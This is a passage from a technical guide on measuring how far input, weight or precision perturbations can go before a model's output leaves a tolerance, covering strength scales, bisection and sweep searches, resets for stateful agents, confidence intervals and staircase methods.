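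Prakash R and colleagues round perturbed counts to whole numbers, so a count changes only if the noise is at least 0.5 in size. For a column with a standard deviation of 1.2, a strength of 10% gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, and about 3 values in 100,000 change. At a strength of 50%, about 40% of values change. The column is therefore effectively undisturbed over the lower part of the sweep. To deal with this, they enlarge the noise for such columns, which is reasonable as long as the tester reports the enlargement.

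Categories such as region or season can't be changed by a small amount. PiML instead selects each row with probability p and redraws its category according to how common the categories are. If A, B and C make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data, a redraw returns the original category 34% of the time on average, so at p = 0.3 only about 20% of rows change. Some of the changed rows may also be impossible, such as a winter day at 30 degrees, so Prakash R and colleagues advise against perturbing categories that are closely tied to other columns.

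### Text

For text, strength is usually a count or a rate. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) uses a count, putting typos in 1 to 16 tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes). Sixteen typos would make a 20-token question very hard to read but would barely affect a 2,000-token document. A rate adjusts for length, but the tester still has to specify what it is a share of.

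Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, perturbed 1,000 sentences from five sources by replacing characters at random, deleting whole words, or imitating keyboard slips and scanning errors. They used 13 perturbation rates from 0 to 0.5, tested 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the baseline. The models' curves nearly coincided for word deletion, with a spread of about 2.0% of their mean, compared with 4.8% for random character replacement.

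The difference comes largely from how models split text into tokens. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others alone, but changing one letter can break a familiar word into several unrelated fragments. Tao and colleagues found that character noise disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion at the same rate. Character noise also affects a larger share of words than of characters. At a 10% rate, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one selected character.

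The type of perturbation has a large effect on the crossing point. Tao and colleagues also tested nine models that turn sentences into lists of numbers for comparing meanings. The share of performance these models kept at rate ε was close to e^(−kε), with k about 1.5 for deleted words and between 5.7 and 8.7 for random characters. With a tolerance of a 10% loss, the crossing point is ε = 0.105/k, which is about 7% of words but only 1.2% to 1.9% of characters.

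Even with the same unit, how the tester makes the errors can matter more than the rate. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages with 0, 10, 40 and 70 typos per 100 words. The software used imitates real typing by hitting neighbouring keys, swapping letters typed with different hands and making more mistakes in longer words. On one Gemma model, the paper compared these typos with typos from Wikipedia's edit history and with typos generated without regard to the keyboard layout. The table gives the model's scores on school mathematics problems.

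| Typos per 100 words | Imitated typing | Wikipedia typos | Keyboard ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| 40 | 42.7 | 36.2 | 26.0 |
| 70 | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

Seventy imitated typos did less harm than 40 of either other kind. Zhao and colleagues suggest that human-like mistakes do less harm because similar ones appear in the training data. Other types of damage also differ in how much harm they do at a given severity. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model checking German claims was right 49% of the time after random deletions and 67% of the time after a mixture of replacements, both at a severity of 40%.

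Text perturbations can also fall short of the requested strength, as brightness increases do near white. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes tests in which software altered the passages given to a language model as sources for its answers. Some passages contained nothing the software could alter, such as a number to replace, and in 418 of the 1,323 tabulated cases it changed no passages. The shortfall grew with the number of changes requested. The paper therefore groups results by the number of passages actually altered. The model was fooled in 0.4% of cases with none, 36% with one, 54% with two and 72% with three. Grouping by requested strength would have counted unaltered inputs as perturbed and made the model look more tolerant than it was.

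### Weights and numerical precision

A perturbation can also change the model instead of the input. The simplest version adds Gaussian noise to the *weights*, the parameters that multiply signals inside a neural network. An absolute noise level is a poor scale here because two networks that behave identically could have different crossing points. In many networks, each unit passes positive signals on unchanged and blocks negative ones. In these networks, multiplying all the weights and offsets in one layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But noise of 0.01 on each weight would then be ten times weaker, relative to the weights, in the first layer and ten times stronger in the next. Setting the noise in each layer to s times the standard deviation of that layer's weights removes the problem.

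For quantization, the sweep runs downward from full precision, usually 32 or 16 bits per weight. With b bits there are 2^b possible values. If they are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the gap between neighbours is

Δ = 2 / (2^b − 1),

and rounding moves a weight by at most Δ/2. The gap is about 0.008 at 8 bits, 0.13 at 4 bits, 0.29 at 3 bits and 0.67 at 2 bits. Each bit removed roughly doubles it, so equal steps in bits are far from equal steps in disturbance. Plotting the deviation against Δ puts the sweep on the same footing as one that starts at zero and rises, though the tester will usually want to state the result in bits, for example "within tolerance at 5 bits and beyond it at 4".

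The number of bits doesn't fully describe the perturbation either. If one weight in the layer is 10, evenly spaced values have to cover −10 to 10, and at 8 bits the gap between them is ten times as wide as it would be for a range of −1 to 1. All the other weights in the layer are then rounded more coarsely too. Storing weights in small groups, each with its own range, confines the wider gap to the group that contains the large weight, so two 8-bit versions of the same model can have quite different perturbations.

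Some internal perturbations switch parts off, and the natural measure of their strength is the number of parts disabled. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small network on number sequences and disabled 4, 6 or all 8 of the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a sequence) in a single layer. Averaged over the layers they tried, accuracy stayed close to its level with every head working, even when all 8 were disabled. A tester looking for the strength at which accuracy leaves tolerance would therefore have to disable heads in several layers at once. The average could also hide a layer that the network cannot do without.

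### The two ends of the scale

At the lower end of the scale, the tester learns little from strengths below normal operating variation. Suppose a camera's pictures already contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variances of independent noise add, so an extra 0.005 raises the total only to √(0.02² + 0.005²) = 0.0206. The first useful strength is probably near 0.02. The tester can measure normal variation by photographing the same scene repeatedly, or by counting typos in real messages. The model must stay within tolerance across this variation, so if noise reaches 0.05 on ordinary dim evenings, a model that leaves tolerance at 0.04 isn't ready for use.

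The upper end of the scale is the strength at which the perturbation changes the correct answer. PiML treats the correct response as fixed, which is sensible only for small perturbations. If a tester doubles the floor area of a house, the model should predict a higher price. Prakash R and colleagues point out that a model should react to large changes in important inputs, and that one that doesn't may have learned too little. For example, a model that predicts the same price for every house has an unlimited tolerated range.

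A perturbation can change the correct answer. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a classifier that reads it as a 9 is correct, although D(s) will count an error. Zhao and colleagues kept typos out of numbers because changing a number in a mathematics problem may change its solution. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, the most damaging edits altered the key evidence for a claim. A model that changes its verdict to match the altered evidence may be reasoning well. Whether the new verdict is an error depends on whether the model is meant to judge the evidence supplied or to know the truth independently.

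The answer can also become impossible to recover, as when blur turns a photograph into an even grey. A fall to chance is a warning sign. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures the share of above-chance performance that a model retains,

R = 100 × (A_pert − c) / (A_clean − c),

where A_clean and A_pert are accuracy without and with the perturbation, and c is the accuracy of guessing. With four options, a model that falls from 85% to 40% retains 25% of its advantage over guessing. At R = 0 there is nothing left to lose, but the formula cannot show whether the information is gone or the model has merely failed to use it.

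The tester can often find where the scale should end by showing perturbed inputs to people who have not seen the originals. The scale ends where they give the original answer in fewer than, say, 95% of cases. Zhao and colleagues used human judges for a different purpose, asking at least 15 people per language whether typos looked natural. In English, the judges accepted an average of 10 of 15 sentences with imitated typing errors and about 5 of 15 with errors that ignored the keyboard. Natural-looking typos can still make a sentence unreadable, so to check validity the tester has to ask people for the answer.

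The limit depends heavily on how redundant the input is. Garg and Beck's small network stayed at 50% accuracy up to a corruption rate of 40% before training on damaged sequences, and up to 90% afterward. That range is plausible for its task, because ten surviving numbers out of 100 are enough to work out the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Removing 90% of the words from a short question would usually make it unanswerable.

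Some perturbations never reach this limit. A broken sensor does not change tomorrow's air pollution, so Windmann and colleagues could keep the correct forecast fixed at every severity. Noise on the weights does not change what a photograph shows. In these cases a large deviation is still an error, even when no model could have avoided it. The sensible upper end of the scale is then the worst fault or the lowest precision that the user could plausibly face.

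## Finding the crossing point step by step

Once the tester has fixed the deviation, the tolerance T and the strength scale, they still have to choose which strengths to measure. Each measurement requires running the model on the whole test set, which takes 1,000 predictions for the invented image classifier and could take hours of computing for a river simulation. The common search procedures differ widely in how many measurements they need, and they find different results when the deviation is not monotone.

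Suppose the tester wants to find the classifier's crossing point to a resolution of h = 0.01, and accuracy drops by 4.3 points at a noise strength of 0.20 and by 5.1 points at 0.21. With a tolerance of 5 points, the correct bracket is 0.20 to 0.21. Suppose also that each measurement is exact, so repeating it would give the same number. If outcomes are random, the tester has to repeat measurements. The counts leave out the one extra baseline run that every procedure needs.

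### Sweeping up and sweeping down

An *ascending sweep* takes a step size h and a maximum strength S.

1. Measure D(h), D(2h), D(3h) and so on.
2. Stop at the first strength where D is above T, or at S if there is none.
3. Return the last strength that passed and the first that failed. If nothing failed, return "at least S".

If the k-th strength is the first to fail, the sweep costs k measurements. The classifier fails at 0.21, so it needs 21.

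A *descending sweep* takes the same inputs and starts from the other end.

1. Measure D(S), D(S − h), D(S − 2h) and so on.
2. Stop at the first strength where D is at most T.
3. Return that strength and the failing one just above it.

The search takes (S − p)/h + 1 measurements, where p is the strength that passes. Going from S = 0.50 down to p = 0.20 with h = 0.01 takes 31 measurements.

Sweeps are slow, but they produce part of the deviation curve. With several computers, the tester can measure many strengths at once, because no measurement depends on another. A single ascending sweep can also locate more than one limit. The 2019 paper *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* describes a procedure that starts with a very small perturbation and raises its strength. The lower end of the scale is the strength at which accuracy begins to fall,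 and the upper end is the strength at which the perturbation becomes visually disturbing for people.

### Bisection

*Bisection* needs a bracket to start from, with a strength a that passes and a larger strength b that fails.

1. If b − a is at most h, stop and return a and b.
2. Measure the deviation at the midpoint m = (a + b)/2, rounded to the grid.
3. If D(m) ≤ T, replace a with m. Otherwise replace b with m.
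4. Go back to the first step.

Each measurement halves the bracket, so bisection needs at most log₂((b − a)/h) measurements, rounded up. The tester can use the baseline as a, since it always passes, but has to take one measurement beforehand to confirm that b fails. There are 50 steps of 0.01 between 0 and 0.50, so bisection then needs at most 6 more measurements.

| Measurement | Strength | Drop (points) | Result | Bracket afterwards |
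|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 52 | fails | 0 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 7.9 | fails | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.7 | passes | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 3.6 | passes | 0.18 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 5.1 | fails | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 3.9 | passes | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 4.3 | passes | 0.20 to 0.21 |

Bisection saves more measurements at finer resolutions. At h = 0.001, an ascending sweep would need about 210 measurements, while bisection would need at most 10, including the check at 0.50.

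Bisection is most useful when each measurement takes a long time. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) uses it to find the smallest strength at which one perturbation, added to every image, makes a network misclassify 75% of them. Each measurement requires a long search for such a perturbation. Ten rounds of bisection over the pixel range from 0 to 255 narrow the answer to about a quarter of a pixel level. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the result was 14.9, which an ascending sweep with the same spacing would have reached after about 60 measurements.

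Foolbox, a library for finding perturbations that make a model misclassify an input, can reduce an image's contrast by linear search, with 1,000 steps by default, or by bisection, with 15. Fifteen halvings narrow the crossing point to 1/32,768 of the scale, so bisection is faster and more precise with these defaults. The documentation describes both methods as finding the smallest perturbation that works, but bisection is sure to find it only if the image stays misclassified at every greater reduction.

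Published procedures also differ in which end of the final bracket they return. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, bisect for the largest radius around an image within which at most a chosen share of perturbations cause errors, and return the passing end. The 2018 paper on universal perturbations returns the smallest strength that failed. For the classifier, the first convention gives 0.20 and the second 0.21. A tolerated range should end at a strength that passed, and quoting both ends avoids any confusion. (Anyone copying the pseudocode by Huang and colleagues should correct the midpoint, which it gives as half the difference of the two ends instead of half their sum.)

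### Doubling

Sometimes the tester does not know any strength that fails. *Doubling* finds one, given a first strength s₀ and a ceiling S.

1. Measure D(s₀), D(2s₀), D(4s₀) and so on, until the deviation exceeds T or the next strength would exceed S.
2. If a strength failed, take it and the last one that passed as a bracket, and bisect. (If s₀ itself failed, the bracket starts at 0.)
3. If nothing failed, measure at S, and bisect below it if it fails. If it passes, return "at least S".

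If the crossing point s* is at or above s₀ and doubling reaches a failure before the ceiling, bracketing it takes ⌊log₂(s*/s₀)⌋ + 2 measurements. Starting from 0.05, the classifier passes at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 and fails at 0.40, so bracketing takes 4 measurements. The bracket is 20 steps of 0.01 wide, so bisection needs at most 5 more. Here it needs 4, at 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.21, all of which fail.

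That makes 8 measurements, one more than bisection from 0.50. Doubling is useful when the scale has no natural upper end or the upper end is far away. If the noise scale ran to 100, bisection at the same resolution could take 15 measurements, while doubling would still take 8. If the curve is monotone and s₀ passes, doubling also never tests a strength above twice the crossing point, which is important for simulations that crash when their parameters become extreme.

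### When the deviation is not monotone

On a monotone curve, every procedure finds the same bracket. Suppose the classifier also fails at 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11, and the rest of its curve is unchanged. Its tolerated range then ends between 0.08 and 0.09, because the range must be unbroken from the baseline.

| Search | Measurements | Passing end returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending in steps of 0.01 | 9 | 0.08 |
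| Ascending in steps of 0.04 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Descending from 0.50 in steps of 0.01 | 31 | 0.20 |
| Bisection between 0 and 0.50 | 7 | 0.20 |
| Bisection between 0 and 0.45 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Doubling from 0.05, then bisection | 5 | 0.08 |
| Doubling from 0.03, then bisection | 8 | 0.20 |

The ascending sweep finds the first crossing that its grid can detect. The descending sweep finds the largest tested strength that passes, here 0.20, but the model does not stay within tolerance at every strength below that. Bisection and doubling can return either answer. Moving the upper end of the bisection from 0.50 to 0.45 changes the result from 0.20 to 0.08, and the tester cannot tell from the output that there was another crossing.

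Benjamin (1987), in *The Bisection Method*, worked out which crossings bisection can find on a continuous curve. The lower end of the bracket always passes and the upper end always fails, so the curve must cross the tolerance an odd number of times between them. Each halving keeps a part with an odd number of crossings, and the crossing bisection finds is always a change from pass to fail, which makes it the first, third, fifth and so on, counting from the lowest. If there are 2N − 1 crossings at independent, uniformly random positions, bisection finds each of the N odd-numbered ones with probability 1/N. With three crossings, it therefore has a 50% chance of finding the third instead of the first.

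Huang and colleagues call stepwise searches inefficient and assume monotonicity, meaning that errors become more numerous as the radius grows. They say this is usually true but not rigorously proved. The assumption can fail for their measure, which is the share of perturbations that cause errors. Unlike the worst-case deviation, this share can fall as the radius grows if most of the added perturbations are harmless.

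The practical remedy, given in a footnote in *Sign-OPT* (2019), is to do a fine-grained search first and then use bisection only in a small region. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes this combination as moving an image in a fixed direction by equal small steps until its label changes, then bisecting inside the last step.

With steps of 0.05, the original classifier passes four times and fails at 0.25, which takes 5 measurements. Bisecting the last step takes at most 3 more. The total is at most 8, one more than plain bisection, and the tester has also checked the curve at regular intervals up to the first failure. This method seems the best default unless the tester has good reason to believe that the deviation is monotone.

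Even so, a coarse grid can miss a narrow range of strengths where the model fails, as the sweep in steps of 0.04 does between 0.08 and 0.12. A failing range of width w is certain to contain a tested strength only if w is at least the step size h. If the range is narrower and its position is random, the chance of missing it is 1 − w/h, so steps of 0.01 miss a range of width 0.004 about 60% of the time. Careful testers therefore report the step size and claim only that the model passed at the strengths they tested.

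The tester can claim more if the deviation has a known maximum slope. Suppose a 1% change in a river simulation's inflow can move the predicted water level by at most 1 cm. If the deviation is d₁ at one strength and d₂ at another, a distance g away, then with maximum slope L it cannot exceed

(d₁ + d₂)/2 + L g/2

anywhere between them. With deviations of 3 cm and 5 cm at inflow changes of 10% and 20%, the bound is 4 + 5 = 9 cm. The whole interval is within a tolerance of 10 cm, although the tester measured only its ends. Such a bound is seldom available for a neural network's accuracy, which changes in jumps as individual images change label.

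### When to step down

Stepping down makes sense when the first strength fails. If the classifier failed at 0.05, the baseline and 0.05 would form a bracket, and bisection would start by testing lower strengths. If the crossing point could be hundreds of times smaller than the first strength, dividing by ten is quicker than halving, since going from 1 to 0.001 takes three divisions by ten but ten halvings. The search can end once the strength is below normal operating variation.

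A previous result is also a good place to start. Cheng and colleagues reuse the old distance when the new direction differs only slightly from the old one, since the two distances are probably close. If the label is unchanged at the old distance, they increase the distance by 1% at a time until the label changes. If the label has already changed, they decrease the distance by 1% at a time until the original label returns. They then bisect.

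The same method works for a new version of a model, perhaps with larger steps. If the crossing point has moved from 0.21 to 0.23, steps of 1% need 11 measurements to bracket it, while steps of 10% need only 2, at 0.21 and 0.231. However, starting at the old crossing point can miss a new failure at a lower strength.

The tester may also know that the model will operate under a strong perturbation, and can start there. Suppose a chip runs a network at 4 bits per weight, and the baseline uses 16. If the network fails at 4 bits and passes at 5, a tester who starts at 4 bits and adds one at a time learns this in 2 measurements. Starting at 15 bits and removing one at a time would take 12. The developer then knows that 5 bits is enough, and a failure at 9 bits would not matter to a developer who never uses that setting. But a claim that the network tolerates "5 bits or more" would require tests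 at the settings between 5 and 16 bits.

Some requirements can fail even at strength 0. Deviation from the baseline is always zero there, but if the tester requires the correct label instead, the model fails when it misclassifies the clean image. Huang and colleagues examined such images for four CIFAR-10 networks. For about 4% of the images that one network misclassified, more than 99% of random changes of up to 52.86 (on a scale of 0 to 255) gave the correct label.

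In these cases, bisection has no passing baseline to start from. Huang and colleagues note that gradually reducing the radius would work in theory but be very slow, and they recommend testing at a radius based on the application's needs. Stepping down would find a strength that passes, but if the baseline itself fails, there is no tolerated range.

### Ranges with two ends

When a parameter can move in either direction, the tolerated range has a lower end s₋ and an upper end s₊, and the tester searches outward from 0 for each.

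The model in the earlier example tolerates brightness shifts from −0.10 to +0.30, on a scale from −0.50 to +0.50. At a resolution of 0.01, an ascending sweep needs 11 measurements on the dark side and 31 on the bright side. Bisection needs at most 7 on each side, including the endpoint check.

Bisection needs one end that passes and one that fails. Both −0.50 and +0.50 fail, so the tester has to split the scale at the baseline, which passes, and bisect each side separately.

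If lighting can change in either direction, stating the range as −0.10 to +0.30 keeps all the information. Reporting only "within ±0.10" is correct but leaves out two-thirds of the range on the bright side. Averaging the two ends to get ±0.20 would be wrong, since the model fails at −0.20.

When a parameter is a multiplier, such as playback speed, its baseline is 1 and steps are comparable if they have the same ratio. Halving the speed and doubling it are equally large changes in proportion, even though 0.5 and 2 are at different distances from 1. The test can therefore use factors such as 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331 above the baseline and their reciprocals below it.

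### Resetting between steps

The order of measurements doesn't affect the results for a frozen network, but it can matter a great deal for a system that keeps state, such as an agent that stores notes or a model that adjusts its parameters as it processes inputs.

Suppose an agent has the same deviations as the original classifier, except that every failed step leaves faulty notes in its memory, which add 2 points to the drop at the next step. An ascending sweep first fails at 0.21 and returns 0.20. A descending sweep reaches 0.20 with faulty notes in memory, so the drop there is 6.3 points instead of 4.3. It keeps failing until 0.16, where the drop is 4.9 points, and returns 0.16. Bisection between 0 and 0.50 passes at 0.18, fails at 0.21, and then fails at 0.19 because of the faulty notes, so it returns 0.18. If the tester clears the notes before every step, all three procedures return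 0.20.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures this kind of path dependence, known as hysteresis. The experimenters gave agents a numerical emotional state and compared its path as it fell with its path as it recovered. The area between the two paths was 0 for an agent without memory, 4.36 for one with simple persistence, and 21.19 for one with strong momentum. These results illustrate how memory separates the two paths, but because the experimenters built the persistence in, the numbers don't measure how far apart the paths would be in an ordinary agent.

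The bias can go either way in adaptive image classifiers. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), a classifier using TENT, which updates some of a network's parameters during use, scored 74.37% on images with Gaussian noise. After 160 batches of images with other corruptions and no reset, it scored 76.37% on the same noise at the same severity. This 2-point increase is large relative to a tolerance of 5 points. Scores with two other adaptation methods changed by no more than 0.1 points.

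*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a larger change in the opposite direction. Over 20 visits to the same data, one adapting model's accuracy fell from 41.24% to 34.21%, while the original, unadapted model stayed at 32.52%. A tester who reached a higher noise level only on the twentieth visit could easily blame the noise for the loss.

According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), a language model's final answer usually depends strongly on its own preceding response, whether the earlier conversation was good or bad. If the tester repeats a question in the same conversation with more typing errors each time, an early correct answer may carry over and make the tolerated range look wider than it is. If the tester instead starts with many errors and gradually removes them, wrong answers may carry over.

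The same problem can arise between questions at a single strength. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a run in which the retained text reached about 201 kilobytes after 299 questions, and finds that the dependence between questions grew roughly in line with the amount of text. If users will ask each question in a fresh conversation, the tester should do the same.

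Resetting means restoring the same starting state, which need not be empty. To test an agent after a month of use, the tester can save a copy of its memory, files and adjusted parameters at that point and restore the copy before each measurement. The baseline must also be measured from that copy, or the deviation will include the effect of the month of use.

For some systems, the user wants to know how the model behaves without resets. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) tests adapting models on sequences in which the severity of each corruption changes gradually, and *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) uses sequences that rise from severity 1 to 5 and return to 1. Both report average error rates, which is reasonable for comparing adaptation methods. To find a tolerated range, the tester should keep the upward and downward results separate, because a model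 can pass at a given severity on the way up and fail at the same severity on the way down.

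## Tests with random outcomes

The searches for a crossing point relied on repeated measurements giving the same number. When outcomes are random, a measured drop of 4.3 points is only an estimate. A second test at the same strength might give 3.5 or 5.2, so a step where the drop is close to the tolerance can pass or fail by chance.

The randomness has up to three sources. The test images are a sample of all the images the classifier could be given, and another 1,000 would include a different number of hard ones. The noise is also drawn at random, so the classifier may label an image correctly with one draw and incorrectly with the next. Many language models also generate their outputs partly at random.

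If the tester applies K separate noise draws to each of M images, the variance of the measured drop is

Var(D) = τ²/M + ω²/(MK),

where τ² is the variance between images and ω² is the variance between draws on the same image. Any randomness in the model's own output adds to ω². Suppose τ² = 0.070, ω² = 0.045 and M = 1,000. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.07 points with one draw per image and 0.86 with ten. It can't fall below 0.84 however many draws the tester makes. More images shrink both terms, so a new image is worth more than another draw on an old one if they cost the same. The first term disappears only if the requirement concerns a fixed set of inputs, such as 40 standard flood scenarios.

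### An interval for one step

At a noise strength of 0.20, the invented classifier loses 4.3 points. Suppose that the noise makes n_cw = 80 correct answers wrong and n_wc = 37 wrong answers correct. Give each image a score d, which is 1 if its answer goes from correct to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to correct, and 0 otherwise. The mean of d is the drop, D = (80 − 37)/1,000 = 0.043. Since d² is 1 for every image that changes, the mean of d² is (80 + 37)/1,000 = 0.117. The variance of d is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so the standard error of the drop is

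SE = √{[(n_cw + n_wc)/M − D²] / M} = √[(0.117 − 0.0018)/1,000] = 0.0107.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 4.3 ± 2.1, or about 2.2 to 6.4 points. The tolerance of 5 points lies inside the interval, so this step is undecided. A careful tester passes a step only if the whole interval is within tolerance and fails it only if the whole interval is beyond it.

This rule usually widens the bracket. Suppose 62 answers become wrong and 36 become correct at 0.15, while 112 become wrong and 33 become correct at 0.25. The intervals for the drop in accuracy are 0.7 to 4.5 points at 0.15 and 5.6 to 10.2 points at 0.25. The first step passes and the second fails, so the bracket runs from 0.15 to 0.25, twice as wide as the bracket from the point estimates.

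To settle the step at 0.20, the interval has to extend less than 0.7 points from the estimate. If the estimate stays at 4.3, this takes

M = 1.96² × 0.115 / 0.007² ≈ 9,000 images.

However, if the true drop is exactly 4.3, a new estimate has an even chance of landing above 4.3, and the interval would then still include 5. For an 80% chance of a clear pass, the tester has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number to about 18,400. (Checking the interval after each new batch of images calls for a sequential test, because every extra look is another chance of a false verdict.)

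The required number of images is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the drop and the tolerance. At 0.18, where the drop is 3.6 points, that distance is 1.4 points instead of 0.7, so about 4,600 images would be enough if answers changed at the same rate. Claiming a range up to 0.18 may be more sensible than testing four times as many images to extend it by 0.02.

### Reusing images and noise

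The calculation above compares each image with itself. If the tester instead measured the baseline on one set of 1,000 images and the perturbed accuracy on another, the standard error would be 1.35 points and the interval 1.7 to 6.9. The general rule for two measurements X and Y is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

When both measurements use the same images, a hard image lowers both accuracies. This makes their covariance positive, so the variance of their difference is smaller than it would be with separate sets of images.

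The tester can also reuse the same noise pattern at every strength. For each image, the software draws one pattern z, records the seed (the number that starts the random generator) and uses s·z at strength s. Raising s from 0.20 to 0.21 then changes the noise by only 0.01·z, and few images change label. With fresh noise at each strength, many labels change in both directions for reasons unrelated to strength. The table gives invented counts for a case where the drop grows from 4.3 to 5.1 points.

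| What the steps at 0.20 and 0.21 share | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | 95% interval for the rise of 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and noise | 11 | 3 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Images only | 40 | 32 | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Nothing | not comparable | not comparable | −2.1 to 3.7 |

Only the first design shows that the extra noise did harm, but it doesn't make the estimate of either drop more accurate. If the 1,000 images are unusually easy, every drop in the sweep may be too small, leaving a smooth curve in the wrong place. Repeating the whole sweep with several seeds shows how much the curve's position depends on the noise, and repeating it with new images shows how much it depends on the choice of images.

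Using the same seed helps less with generated text. Once two runs differ by one word, the remaining random numbers apply to different choices, and the runs can end up as far apart as runs with different seeds.

### Why the first exceedance comes early

An ascending sweep can stop too soon at any step below the true crossing point, and once it stops, no later step can correct the mistake.

Suppose the true drops follow the invented curve, which first exceeds 5 points at 0.21 on a grid of 0.01, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. At 0.18, where the true drop is 3.6 points, the measured drop exceeds 5 about 8% of the time, rising to 14% at 0.19 and 24% at 0.20. If every step uses fresh images and noise, these chances accumulate, and the sweep has a 44% chance of stopping at or before 0.20.

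Finer steps make this worse. Steps of 0.001 give the sweep ten times as many chances to stop early, so it ends at 0.20 or below about 99% of the time, typically near 0.17. Levitt (1971) raises the same objection to the method of limits in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, a paper on measuring what people can hear. The method's estimates can be substantially biased, and the bias depends on the step size and the starting level.

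Using the same images and noise at every step limits the problem because the errors then rise and fall together. If the error were identical at every step, the sweep would stop at 0.20 or below only when that error exceeded 0.7 points. This would happen 24% of the time, no matter how small the steps were.

Changing the stopping rule also helps. These are the chances of a false stop at 0.20 or below in the same example, with steps of 0.01 and new data at each step.

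| Stopping rule | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|
| First exceedance | 44% |
| Two exceedances in a row | 4.5% |
| First exceedance that a repeat on fresh data confirms | 8% |
| The same, with four times as many images in the repeat | 2% |

Requiring two exceedances in a row needs no extra data, but it can miss a failing range only one step wide. It also tends to stop late. At 0.21 the true drop is 5.1 points, so a measurement there exceeds the tolerance only 54% of the time. The rule is much weaker if the steps share noise, because a false exceedance at one step then makes another likely at the next.

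Confirming with fresh data avoids these problems, although the tester has to set images aside in advance. The repeat measurement is unbiased because the tester did not select it for being high. The tester did select the first measurement that way, so the two should not be averaged.

Fitting a curve uses measurements on both sides of the crossing point, so the tester has to continue the sweep past the first result that exceeds the tolerance. In *Up-and-Down*, Oron and Flournoy (2024) recommend *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that the curve never decreases. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the measured drops at 0.18, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 are 3.8, 4.9, 4.1 and 5.6 points. The decrease from 4.9 to 4.1 violates the assumption, so the method replaces both values with their average, 4.5. Their preferred version places this average at 0.195 and draws straight lines between the points,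 which puts the crossing at about 0.202.

The fit hides real dips because it smooths out every dip as noise. It also gives the most likely crossing point, whereas a user usually wants a strength at which the model is known to pass. For most tests, a good approach is probably to locate the crossing with a fitted curve and then use fresh data to test the strength the tester intends to quote.

### Staircases

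A sweep measures many inputs at each strength, while a *staircase* runs one trial at a time, on a randomly chosen input, and uses the result to pick the next strength. Staircases suit slow trials, such as an agent's hour-long attempt at a task.

According to *upndown Package Vignette 1* (Oron, 2025), the method began in the Second World War as a way to find the drop height at which explosives went off half the time. Dixon and Mood published a way of analysing such data in 1948. The hearing researcher Georg von Békésy had independently developed nearly the same procedure for finding the faintest sound a listener can detect.

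The simplest rule is one-up one-down.

1. Test one input at strength s.
2. If it passes, raise the strength by one step. If it fails, lower it by one step.
3. Repeat.

Let p be the probability of passing at the current strength. The staircase moves up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p. It tends to climb when p is above one half and descend when p is below one half, so it settles around the strength at which half the trials pass.

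Levitt recommends continuing a staircase until it has changed direction at least six or eight times, then averaging the strengths at which it turned. If a staircase turns at 0.40, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.35, the average is about 0.39, though four turns are too few for a real test. The only assumption Levitt considers essential is that the pass rate changes in only one direction as strength increases. If the pass rate crosses one half several times, a staircase can settle around any strength where it falls through one half.

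The staircase method needs fewer subjects than running fixed numbers of tests at preset levels, because it puts most trials close to the point of interest. *Staircase bioassay* (1991), a paper on biological tests, reports that it can estimate the 50% point equally precisely with up to four-fifths fewer subjects.

A small change makes the staircase settle at a higher pass rate. The tester raises the strength only after two passes in a row and lowers it after any failure. A sequence of trials at one strength can then end in three ways:

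- pass, pass, with probability p², which moves the staircase up
- fail, with probability 1 − p, which moves it down
- pass, fail, with probability p(1 − p), which also moves it down

The total probability of moving down is (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p². The staircase balances where the two directions are equally likely:

p² = 1 − p², so p² = 1/2 and p = 0.707.

The rule therefore settles at a pass rate of 70.7%. Levitt's version lowers the level after two correct answers because quieter sounds are harder to hear, whereas a classifier's task gets harder as the noise gets stronger.

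Neither rule suits a tolerance of 5% failures. A plain staircase settles at 50% failures, and the two-pass rule settles at 29%. Few trials are at strengths where failures are rare, so an estimate of the 5% point depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

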